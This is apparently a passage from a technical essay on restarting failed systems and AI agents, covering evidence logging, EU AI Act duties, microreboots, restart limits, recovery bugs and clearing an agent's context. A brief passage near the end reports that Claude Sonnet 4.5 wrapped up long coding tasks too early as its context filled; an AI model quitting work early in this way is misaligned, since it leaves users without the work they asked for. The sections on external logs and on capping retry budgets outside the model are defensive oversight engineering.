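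The other two robot items, the cause of the reset and the last task, take only a few bytes. Many small computers have a hardware register that records the cause of the last reset, but the start-up software may clear it, so that software should first copy the value to permanent storage. Just before each task begins, the program can write the task's number to memory that survives a reset. An engineer might learn from the two records that the watchdog fired during route planning, and would then at least know where to start looking.

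### Keeping the log outside the agent

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's earlier single-container design made debugging difficult. Engineers could monitor the container, an isolated environment on a server, only through a live stream of events. A bug in the harness, a packet lost from the stream and a container that had gone offline all looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. But the container often held the customer's data, so in practice the engineers could not debug it.

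Because the log is now outside both the harness and the sandbox, either part can restart without losing it. A new harness continues from the last event in the log. If the sandbox fails, the harness treats this as a tool-call error and passes it to the model, which can try again in a new sandbox built from a standard recipe.

The three failures should now also look different in the log. A dead sandbox leaves a failed tool call, and a crashed harness leaves a log that breaks off. If a packet is lost on its way to someone watching the session, the log is still complete. The typical wait for a session's first output also fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need.

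An external log still has gaps, because a crash just after an action may keep the harness from recording that action. The harness can reduce this problem by recording each action before starting it and the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the investigator knows to check whether the action took place.

The log may also differ from what the model received. In Anthropic's design, the harness can reorganise or trim events before putting them into the context window, while the full history stays in the log. The full log helps recovery, because messages removed by summarising would otherwise be lost, but it can mislead an investigator. In the Claude Code bug of March 2026, the program kept removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its context. A log containing all of that reasoning would have looked normal. The harness should therefore record the exact input to each model call, or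 at least enough detail about each change to reconstruct that input.

The sandbox is another weak point because a new one is so easy to build that there is little reason to keep the old one. Anthropic's account includes no step for saving a failed sandbox before replacing it. Brezinski and Killalea similarly complained in 2002 that reinstalling a system had become much easier while saving the evidence had not. A short script that copies the files and the list of running processes before each replacement would fix most of this problem, if the sandbox still responds.

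### Storage, privacy and delay

Text takes up little space. A context of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is less than a megabyte. Saving the whole context at each of 500 model calls would take about 400 megabytes, but most of that would be repetition, and saving only the changes would take a few megabytes. Memory dumps and sensor recordings are far larger. A sensible compromise is to keep everything briefly and keep anything connected with a failure for longer.

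Ezell and colleagues recommend much the same for activity logs, and they recommend storing logs longer from the start when an incident would be more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. If a fault is discovered in the sixth week, the model's developer may therefore have no record of it. Some approved customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so they have to keep their own logs if they want to be able to investigate.

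Complete records contain private material, including messages, documents and sometimes passwords. Brezinski and Killalea say that collecting evidence should not give anyone access to information they could not normally see. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving fuller logs only to investigators who need them. Developers can also design systems so that saved records contain fewer secrets. Anthropic keeps customers' access tokens outside the sandbox to protect the tokens from attackers, so a saved copy of the sandbox should not contain them.

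Recording can also interfere with the system. American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War declined to fit data recorders to Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. That fear is reasonable for an untested recorder, which is a good reason to test it well before anyone needs it.

If the system is causing harm, stopping it comes before saving anything. An operator can often stop an agent without restarting it, by pausing its process or withdrawing its access to outside services, which leaves its memory intact. But a robot arm moving towards a person needs an emergency stop, and the investigator will have to rely on what the rolling buffer recorded.

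### Legal duties to keep evidence

In the European Union, the AI Act requires some record-keeping for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and AI safety components in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed that July, postponed several of the rules. The dates are now as follows.

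| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Build in automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for the cause | 2 August 2026 |

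Article 12 requires less than an investigator would want. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article doesn't mention memory dumps or full contexts. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. A high-risk agent could probably comply and still lose most of the checklist items at every restart.

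Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Restarting the system and continuing to use it would not be enough. Other laws, especially those on data protection, override the six-month minimum for keeping logs where they differ from it.

Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, so the provider need not rush the analysis.

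It is unclear whether a restart counts as altering the system. The ban covers investigations that alter the system before the provider has told the authorities, and someone who restarts a server to restore service may not be investigating anything. But a restart can destroy evidence of the cause. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include temporary downtime in their examples of incidents and malfunctions, so a hang that ends with a restart can fall under these rules if it leads to serious harm. The cautious course is to save the state first and, if the restart would discard evidence and can safely wait, to inform the authorities before restarting.

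Article 73 probably has little practical effect for now. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies from 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. But the section defining high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, so for many industrial robots, any duty to keep logs will have to come from machinery law.

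Ezell and colleagues propose going much further than the Act. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested logging agents' inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace the source of any harm. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for every component and a history of changes to each model version. For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the same model version and runtime environment that were involved. A developer could easily fail to provide this if the restart also installs an update. If the developer then retires the old version, investigators won't be able to run it, even if the logs are perfect.

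## How much to restart and when to stop trying

After saving the evidence, the operator has to choose how much of the system to restart. Restarting too little leaves the wrong state in place, while restarting too much takes longer than necessary and discards work that was fine.

Mercury, a satellite ground station at Stanford University, ran mainly on five programs, and its operators ended most failures by rebooting. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) found that recovery took about 25 seconds when they restarted everything, whichever program had failed, and between 5.6 and 20.9 seconds when they restarted only the failed program. But the program that controlled the radio was the slowest to restart and failed about every ten minutes, while the others ran for five hours or more between failures. Weighted by these rough failure rates, the average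 recovery time falls only from 25 seconds to 20. Candea and colleagues therefore suggest dividing a system into programs partly according to how often each piece fails and how long it takes to restart.

### Crash-only software and microreboots

Restarting one part of a system is safe only if the rest can cope without it for a moment. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building programs that people can stop only by crashing them and start only by running their recovery code. Every program will crash sooner or later, so it needs recovery code anyway, and a separate clean-shutdown procedure is one more thing that can go wrong. Recovery code that runs at every start also gets far more testing than code that runs only after a crash. The mechanism for stopping the program is outside it, so the operating system, for example, can kill a process even if its code has hung.

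A *microreboot* applies this idea to a single component inside a running program. It depends on several design conditions.

| Condition | Why a microreboot needs it |
|---|---|
| Small components with strict boundaries | Each one restarts quickly and can't easily damage its neighbours |
| Important data in separate stores, such as a database | The restart doesn't lose the data or leave it half written |
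| No direct references from one component to another | Nothing still points to the old copy |
| Requests with a time limit that are safe to repeat | Callers can wait briefly and try again |
| Resources on a lease that expires | The system gets back memory, locks and processor time from a component that has gone |

A request is safe to repeat if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Looking up a price is safe to repeat, but making a payment isn't unless it carries a number that lets the bank recognise the duplicate.

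In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested restarting individual components on an auction site modelled on eBay. They injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data, while a program imitated users. Restarting components was enough in 19 cases, counting two in which the bad value disappeared by itself after one failed call. Five of the others required restarting the whole server process or the operating system.

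| What they restarted | Average time |
|---|---|
| One component or a linked group | 0.4–0.8 seconds |
| The web front end | 1.0 second |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process | 19.1 seconds |

In a comparison using three faults and 500 simulated users, each restart of the server process caused an average of 3,917 failed requests, compared with 78 for each microreboot. The site served no users while the process was down, and requests kept failing after it came back because the restart had erased the users' session data, which the process kept in memory.

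In four of the 19 cases, the site resumed service but someone still had to correct the database by hand. One such fault swapped the IDs of two users. Restarting the whole process wouldn't have corrected the data either. The experiment also favored restarts, because many of the injected faults were damaged values in memory, which a restart removes for good. In a real system, the bug that damaged those values could damage them again.

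Microreboots also clear less than full restarts. In one test, a component opened its own connection to the database, locked some data and shared the connection with another component. The lock survived a microreboot of the first component because the second still held the connection open. Killing the whole process would have released the lock at once. Shared caches also survive microreboots. As designers move more data into protected stores, a restart loses less work but also cleans up less.

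The technique suits websites, where each request is short and independent. It is harder to apply to an agent three hours into a task, because much of what the agent needs is in one long conversation.

### From the smallest restart to the largest

If the operator doesn't know which part holds the wrong state, the usual approach is to start with the smallest restart and work up to the largest. The auction site's recovery program restarted components first, then the web front end, the application, the server process and finally the operating system. The program called a person if the failure continued after all of these restarts or if the same failure kept coming back.

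Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, modelled recovery using real cases from eleven production systems. Their formulas give the average recovery time and the share of time a system is unavailable, so that a designer can compare strategies. A much simpler calculation shows the main trade-off. Suppose a small restart takes *a* seconds and works with probability *p*, a large one takes *b* seconds and always works, and the operator needs *d* seconds to find out that the small one has failed. Starting small then takes, on average,

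*a* + (1 − *p*)(*d* + *b*)

This is less than *b* if *p* is greater than (*a* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*).

With figures close to the auction site's, the small restart takes 0.5 seconds (*a*) and the larger one takes 19 (*b*). If the operator learns the result immediately, trying the small restart first saves time on average even if it works only 3% of the time. If learning the result takes ten seconds, the small restart has to work 36% of the time, and if it takes a minute, 77%. A slow health check can cancel most of the benefit of a fast restart. When a failure takes several minutes to recognise, going straight to the larger restart is often quicker, but the time saved may not justify losing valuable work or evidence.

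Operators can also change the conditions the program runs in. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) argues that a new or modified execution environment can often deal with failures caused by Mandelbugs. If two restarts on one machine have failed, starting the same program on a different machine is a sensible next step.

### Limits on automatic restarts

Automatic restarts need a limit because a program can otherwise repeat a useless restart indefinitely. Mercury's recovery program kept a record of past restarts for this reason.

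In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, a *supervisor* process restarts the processes below it when they fail. The programmer sets how many restarts it may make in a given period, and the default is one in five seconds. If a supervisor exceeds its limit, it stops everything below it and then itself. The supervisor above may then restart that whole branch, so exceeding the limit at one level can lead to a larger restart at the next. The number of runs multiplies across levels. With three levels that each allow four restarts, and therefore five runs, a process that crashes immediately can run 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times before the program stops.

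Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their services, restarts a crashed container after a delay. Under its long-standing defaults, the delay starts at 10 seconds and doubles after each crash, up to five minutes. It resets to 10 seconds once the container has run for ten minutes without problems. A container that crashes immediately gets about 15 restarts in the first hour and 12 an hour after that, until someone intervenes.

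Neither default catches every persistent fault. Suppose a client program sends documents to a model server, and one document crashes it. The client puts that document at the back of its queue and sends it again 12 minutes after the server returns. Each restart takes 30 seconds. With unlimited restarts, the server crashes about 115 times a day but is running 96% of the time, so an occasional health check will usually pass. Each crash also loses any other requests the server was handling.

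Kubernetes' growing delay has no effect here because the server always runs for more than ten minutes. Erlang's default limit has no effect either, because the crashes are more than five seconds apart. But a limit of four restarts an hour stops the server at the fifth crash, about an hour after it first started. Whoever investigates will find five crashes at regular intervals, each just after the same document arrived.

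If automatic restarts stop and nobody responds for half an hour, the server is down for as long as it would have been during 60 restarts, which is about 12.5 hours of crashing. For this server, it might be better to alert someone at the limit and keep restarting. A firm stop is better if each attempt does harm, as when an agent sends the same payment again after every restart. With either policy, counting restarts per day as well as per minute helps catch slow loops like this one. The formula for failed restarts would miss it because each restart appears to succeed for 12 minutes.

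### Overload that outlasts its trigger

A restart can cause a new failure if too many requests are waiting when the service returns. Suppose a model server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800. Each client waits five seconds for an answer, then tries again, up to twice. If every request times out, 800 new requests a second become 2,400 attempts a second. The server works through its queue in order, including requests whose clients have already given up, so its answers arrive too late and the clients keep retrying.

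Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. The trigger might be a brief network fault or the first restart. Another restart empties the queue but doesn't stop the 2,400 attempts a second. The queue then grows by 1,400 requests a second, so in less than four seconds new requests are again waiting too long. The operator has to reduce the load, by turning some users away or switching off retries, and then let traffic back in gradually.

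Candea and Fox warned that repeated requests could overload a recovering component and make it fail again. They recommended limiting retries and giving clients different waiting times so that they don't all retry at once. Requests can also carry an expiry time, which lets the server discard any that no longer matter. During a restart, a separate program can hold back new requests.

Restarting some machines can overload the ones that stay up. Candea and colleagues doubled the load on a cluster of two servers and then restarted the server process on one of them. The other took all the traffic, and 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds. With a microreboot instead, three requests did. In a cluster of eight, a full process restart delayed nine requests by more than eight seconds. Restarting a few machines at a time is therefore much safer than restarting half of them together.

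### Bugs in the recovery code

*An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2018) examined 103 bugs in how ZooKeeper, Hadoop MapReduce, Cassandra and HBase recover from crashes. These four systems store or process data across many machines.

| What went wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect repair of state after the crash | 29 | A crashed task's ID stayed on a list, so its replacement could not save its results |
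| Recovery collided with other work | 22 | Two parts of the system both tried to recover the same machine |
| The system missed the crash or noticed it late | 18 | A manager program restarted so quickly that other programs did not realise it had lost its records |
| Backups were missing or wrong | 17 | A crash between two file updates left the files inconsistent |
| The system misjudged its state after the crash | 17 | A restarted machine counted old votes and made itself leader |

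In the example of the missed crash, the fast restart was part of the problem. A slower one would have given the other programs time to detect that something was wrong.

These bugs can do more damage than the original crash. Eleven brought down a whole cluster, another 28 made individual machines unavailable, and 22 caused problems such as lost or inconsistent data. Fifteen appeared only when another crash occurred during recovery. In one, a machine crashed while taking over data from another that had already crashed, which left the data permanently locked. An impatient operator can create the same conditions by restarting a second machine while the first is still recovering.

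Twelve of the developers' first fixes were incomplete: four introduced new bugs, two missed some cases, and six only made the failure less likely. Gao and colleagues selected bugs that had clear reports and available fixes, so the study can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails. But it suggests that testing recovery is practical, because 97% of the bugs needed no more than four machines to reproduce, and 87% needed at most three crashes and one reboot. Before an outage, a team could test its restart procedure on a small copy of its system, including a second crash halfway through.

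### When a language model chooses the action

Some teams now use language models to diagnose failures and propose repairs. Qi, Luan and colleagues tested five language models on 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop made up of many small services (*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, 2026). They introduced each fault themselves, so they knew the cause, and they listed valid repairs for each incident. The models had to identify the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action and its target.

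The models were much better at diagnosis than at repair. Even after a correct diagnosis, 59–75% of the actions they proposed were invalid when they had only instructions or a few worked examples. When the system also retrieved relevant material for them, 40–62% were invalid, and the results varied greatly by fault.

| Fault | Incidents | Usual repair | Valid proposals, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
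| Failed service instance | 36 | Restart the service | 92–100% |
| Network delay | 13 | Restart the service | 92–100% |
| Overloaded processor | 36 | Run more copies | 100% |
| Web request errors or aborts | 87 | Undo a configuration change | 15–100% |
| Memory shortage | 34 | Raise the memory limit | 29–65% |
| Failed or wrong name lookup | 96 | Repair the lookup | 0% |

A restart was the usual repair in only 49 of the 302 incidents, and the models handled those well. For a lookup fault, restarting the affected service leaves the broken lookup rule in place. The zero in the last row may exaggerate the models' weakness. In a live test of one model, its plans for these faults often didn't name the dependency to repair, and the scoring gave no credit for incomplete plans.

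That live test does not show whether the scoring was fair. The plans restored service in 146 incidents, but Qi and colleagues counted a plan as a success only if it was already on their list of valid repairs, so some of the "invalid" plans might have worked too. They also tested only Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM, and the leading American models may do better.

Given the correct diagnosis, a simple table that assigned one action to each type of fault produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time. The best model produced one in 60.5% of the cases it diagnosed correctly, so in this test, letting a model choose the action was hardly better than looking it up in the table.

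*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) proposes using such a table for failures inside an agent. The proposed program classifies the failure, chooses a matching action and checks the result.

| Failure | First response | When to stop or ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| A tool times out | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool | Repeated timeouts, or no substitute |
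| The agent calls a tool with invalid arguments | Correct the arguments | The tool rejects them repeatedly |
| Retrieved information is out of date | Retrieve it again or try another source | The evidence is still inadequate |
| Sources contradict each other | Check an independent source | The budget runs out before the conflict is resolved |
| The agent repeats itself without progress | End the loop and replan from a stable checkpoint | The recovery budget runs out |

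The budget limits retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to a stronger model, time and cost. Failed attempts count against it as well.

In a test on 100 simulated tasks with injected faults, the method completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for full replanning. Full replanning discards the failed attempt, so it is the closest of the three to a clean restart. In a separate test, every method had the same number of recovery attempts. The table shows the share of runs that still failed.

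| Recovery attempts allowed | Matched action | Full replanning | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Choosing the right action matters most when few attempts are available. With five attempts, retrying works almost as well, probably because the simulator drew new faults for each attempt, so many went away on their own. Identical retries would not fix a persistent fault, so the matched action should have a larger advantage there. However, the researchers wrote the table for the same kinds of failure that they injected, and a real service will produce some that the table does not cover. In a small trial with a live language model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the trial does not show which is better.

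Together, the two studies support letting a model diagnose the fault while ordinary code decides which actions it may take without approval. Those actions could include restarting a failed service that keeps no data of its own. Suresh Babu and Agrawal advise stronger checks, and possibly human confirmation, for irreversible actions such as purchases and account changes. The code should also keep the count of attempts outside the model's context, so that clearing the context doesn't reset the limit.

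## Clearing the context of an LLM agent

The smallest useful restart for an LLM agent is often a new conversation. This can help because a language model chooses each word based on all the text in its context, including its own mistakes. If an agent fails at a repair and tries again in the same conversation, the second attempt builds partly on the failed one.

### How earlier mistakes mislead a model

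Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured the effect by giving ten models problems with a wrong answer already in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Nothing in the conversation identified the answer as wrong. Large commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did 38% worse on maths and 40% worse on coding than without the wrong answer. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

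Correct answers in the context also caused a problem. When the conversation already contained one working solution to a coding problem, the models tended to repeat it, even though other solutions existed. An agent stuck on a bug usually needs a new idea, and a context full of variations on the old one makes the agent less likely to find one.

A coding agent normally has an advantage over the models in this experiment, because it can run its code and read the error message. But the benefit of further attempts still fades quickly. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models repeatedly correct their own programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They described the effectiveness of attempt *t* with the curve

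*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−*λt*)

where *E*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at first and *λ* is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / *λ* attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, *λ* was 0.46, so the half-life was 1.5 attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.11, which gives a half-life of 0.6. Most of the models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn report that a well-timed fresh start, with only the original problem in the context, can restore some of it.

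The curve does not prove that the old attempts caused the decline. Models solve the easy problems first, so the problems left for the fourth attempt are harder than those left for the second. Effectiveness would therefore decline even if every attempt began with an empty context.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) controlled the share of errors in a model's history and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, and larger models were no better protected. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

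### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence for starting a new conversation comes from an experiment on ordinary chats. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the simulated user first asks how long it will take the boy to be ready, then mentions in separate messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

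On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. The researchers ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from consistency. They found that the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. The score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%.

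The models typically offered a full solution too early, guessed the missing details and kept relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. Reasoning before answering did not prevent this, since the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of the other models. The result for Qwen3 may differ because the tasks were different. Ignoring an old error in a fully specified task may be easier than dropping an assumption about what the user wants.

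Two models also had the instructions repeated to them. The table gives their average scores on coding, database queries, tool calls and maths.

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new chat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again in the same chat | 66.5 | 76.6 |
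| Each message repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful for deciding whether to clear a context. In both, the last message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when its earlier answers were still in the chat.

The difference is larger for the conversations that had gone wrong. A simulated conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the final restatement could help only in the 40.9% of conversations where GPT-4o had not yet done so. It produced a correct answer in 17.5% of all conversations, or 43% of those that had gone wrong. A new chat fails only 9.1% of the time, so even if all those failures fell among the conversations that had gone wrong, starting again would have fixed 78% of that group.

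Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, and to put all their requirements in the first message. Repeating a vague opening request in a new chat would bring back the original problem. The advice does not apply to every long conversation, however. When the researchers had two models translate a document a few sentences at a time, quality did not drop, because each new piece left the earlier work valid.

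### Unclear requests and newer models

In a February 2026 reply, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame unclear requests. Users leave things out, and a model trained to be helpful fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the first answer, the model treats this as approval. The researchers argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the missing information is not in the conversation.

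Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request and passes that to the assistant.

| Model | Everything in one message | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The argument about missing information is convincing for the early messages but weaker for the last one, because by then the simulated user has supplied every piece. The mediator also resets the context, because the assistant receives only the rewritten request, without its own earlier answers. One of the mediator's generated rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. So the gains are just as consistent with the explanation that old answers mislead the model. The mediator's rules were also generated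 from the same kind of simulated conversation that the researchers tested it on, so it may help real users less.

A training experiment counts more directly against the reply. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five small models to ask for missing details or wait for them. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a long conversation as it would have answered the same request in a single message. On maths problems, this closed 75–100% of the gap. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models already had the ability. If developers of larger models can do the same, users will have less need to start new conversations.

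Newer models have improved only somewhat. Laban's team repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat gave worse answers over several turns than in a single turn.

The loss can be smaller when a model looks up its facts. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models questions in pieces, and the models searched a collection of documents before each reply. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Some of the errors therefore arose in the search, before the model had read any documents. Repeating the earlier messages nearly closed the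 gap for some of the search systems but not for others. An operator whose agent answers from the wrong documents should check what it searched for, because a new conversation that leads to the same poor search will probably fail too.

### A formula for repeated attempts

The studies of chats don't directly measure what an agent gains from a clean context after a failed task. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a simple model of this. An agent's first attempt has a clean context and succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it fails, the failure stays in the context, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. The agent then succeeds within *K* attempts with probability

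*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt works. The second is the chance that the first attempt fails but at least one of the remaining *K* − 1 attempts works. If the harness cleared the context before every attempt, and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one attempt works would be 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*K*.

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a commercial coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Verdent solved 76.1% of them on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. These figures give a *p*₀ of 0.761 and a *p*₁ of 0.113.

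| Attempts allowed | Failed attempts stay in the context | Clean, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 99.9% |

If this were right, clearing the context after a failure would raise the next attempt's chance of success from 11% to 76%.

However, the evidence for it is weak. Yang reports that the formula fits the data with an error below 0.001, but he chose *p*₁ to match the 81.2%, the only figure left to explain. The formula would have fitted any result from 76.1% to 100% equally well.

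It is also unclear whether Verdent's attempts shared a context. Yang's caption says they did, but Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* mentions only "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and counts a problem as solved if any of them worked. It compares this to the way developers experiment through "iterative trials and rollbacks", and a rollback might well remove the failed attempt. If each attempt did start afresh, the figures don't show how earlier failures affect later attempts.

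Several of the paper's proofs are also wrong. One treats a quantity as larger when it is smaller, and the proof that clean restarts are better starts from the opposite of the model's premise. The rule for choosing the best task length relies on a second derivative with the wrong sign, so by the paper's own expression it gives the worst length. The basic formula is correct, and a clean restart does help if *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀. But that conclusion follows from the assumption and doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

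### Why fresh starts also fall short

Yang's paper also includes results for two coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, that started each attempt from scratch. They too fell far short of the prediction for independent attempts. The last column of this table applies Yang's formula to them as if their failures had stayed in the context.

| Agent | First attempt | All attempts | Predicted for independent attempts | *p*₁ from Yang's formula |
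|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent (3 attempts) | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 11.3% |
| USEagent (5 attempts) | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenHands (5 attempts) | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 6.5% |

According to the formula, the chance of success after a failure drops by 80% for USEagent and 76% for OpenHands, although neither had a failure left in its context to cause this. Verdent's chance drops by 85%, so most or all of its drop could have the same cause as the other two.

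Yang attributes the shortfall of the fresh starts to differences in task difficulty. The agent fails some tasks every time, perhaps because it lacks some knowledge or the instructions are misleading. These failures come from systematic faults, so a clean context does not prevent them.

A simple alternative to Yang's formula assumes that the agent can never do a share *h* of the tasks and that each clean attempt at any other task succeeds with probability *c*. The agent then solves a share (1 − *h*)[1 − (1 − *c*)^*K*] of the tasks within *K* attempts. This fits Verdent's figures exactly if Verdent can never do 19% of the tasks and succeeds in 94% of its attempts at the rest. For USEagent, the values are 50% and 67%, and for OpenHands, 55% and 60%.

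This exact fit proves no more than Yang's does, because it uses two adjustable values to match two figures. But it shows that Verdent's results can be explained without assuming that old attempts do any harm. A result for two attempts would help only a little to distinguish the explanations, since Yang's formula predicts 78.8% and the alternative 80.9%, a difference of about ten tasks out of 500. A better test would be to take the tasks that an agent has failed once, copy each conversation and workspace, and let one copy continue while the other starts again. Any difference in success would come from the context, because both copies would face equally hard tasks.

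The two explanations lead to different expectations after a failure. Under the alternative explanation, using its values for Verdent, a task that has failed once has a 79% chance of being one the agent never solves. A second clean attempt would succeed 20% of the time, and a third less than 2%. An operator who expected each clean start to succeed 76% of the time would waste many attempts.

Real agents probably have both problems. The planted-error experiments show that old mistakes can do harm, and the fresh-start results show that removing them often isn't enough. A clean start takes little effort and is well worth trying once after two or three failures in the same conversation. If that fails too, the operator should change something else, such as the model, the tools or the instructions. If the earlier attempts changed files, the operator should restore those too.

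### Clearing or summarising

Starting over also discards useful information, such as which repairs have already failed. A common compromise, called *compaction*, is to replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. But a model writes the summary from the same context that misled the agent, so a mistaken assumption may appear in it as fact.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of the conversation, its average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7. Its coding score improved, but its score on database queries fell from 52.5 to 44.9. With a memory system that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later, the model averaged 56.5, still far below the 73.9 it scored with the mediator. Shortening the context was evidently not enough. The mediator stated the task clearly, while a general summary may mix the user's requirements with the model's guesses.

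Users can do something similar by hand. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has told it into a list, then starting a new conversation with that list. The user should first delete anything that came from the model. For longer tasks, an agent also needs a note on its progress, which can carry over mistakes too.

Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long coding tasks too early as its context filled. The company called this behaviour "context anxiety". Compaction, which summarises the earlier history, shortened the context, but the behaviour continued. Anthropic therefore had the harness clear the context completely at intervals and start a new agent with a structured handover note. This kept the work going, but it made the harness more complicated, added delay and used more tokens. Each new agent also depended on the note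 for anything it could not learn from the files.

The fault was in the model, and a nearly full context triggered it. Each reset removed the trigger for a while but left the fault in place. Restarting was sensible here because the engineers knew which behaviour they were working around and could check whether it came back.

Anthropic ran the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness and found that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". A later version of the harness ran each agent in one continuous session and used compaction when the context grew too long.

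A workaround like this can easily stay in place after the fault is gone. If a harness always clears the context before it fills, nobody sees how a new model would handle a full one. To find out, the team has to turn the resets off and compare the results. In later work on the harness, an Anthropic engineer first removed many components at once, which made the results worse without showing which components still mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time and checked the effect on the finished software.

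## What outlasts an agent's restart

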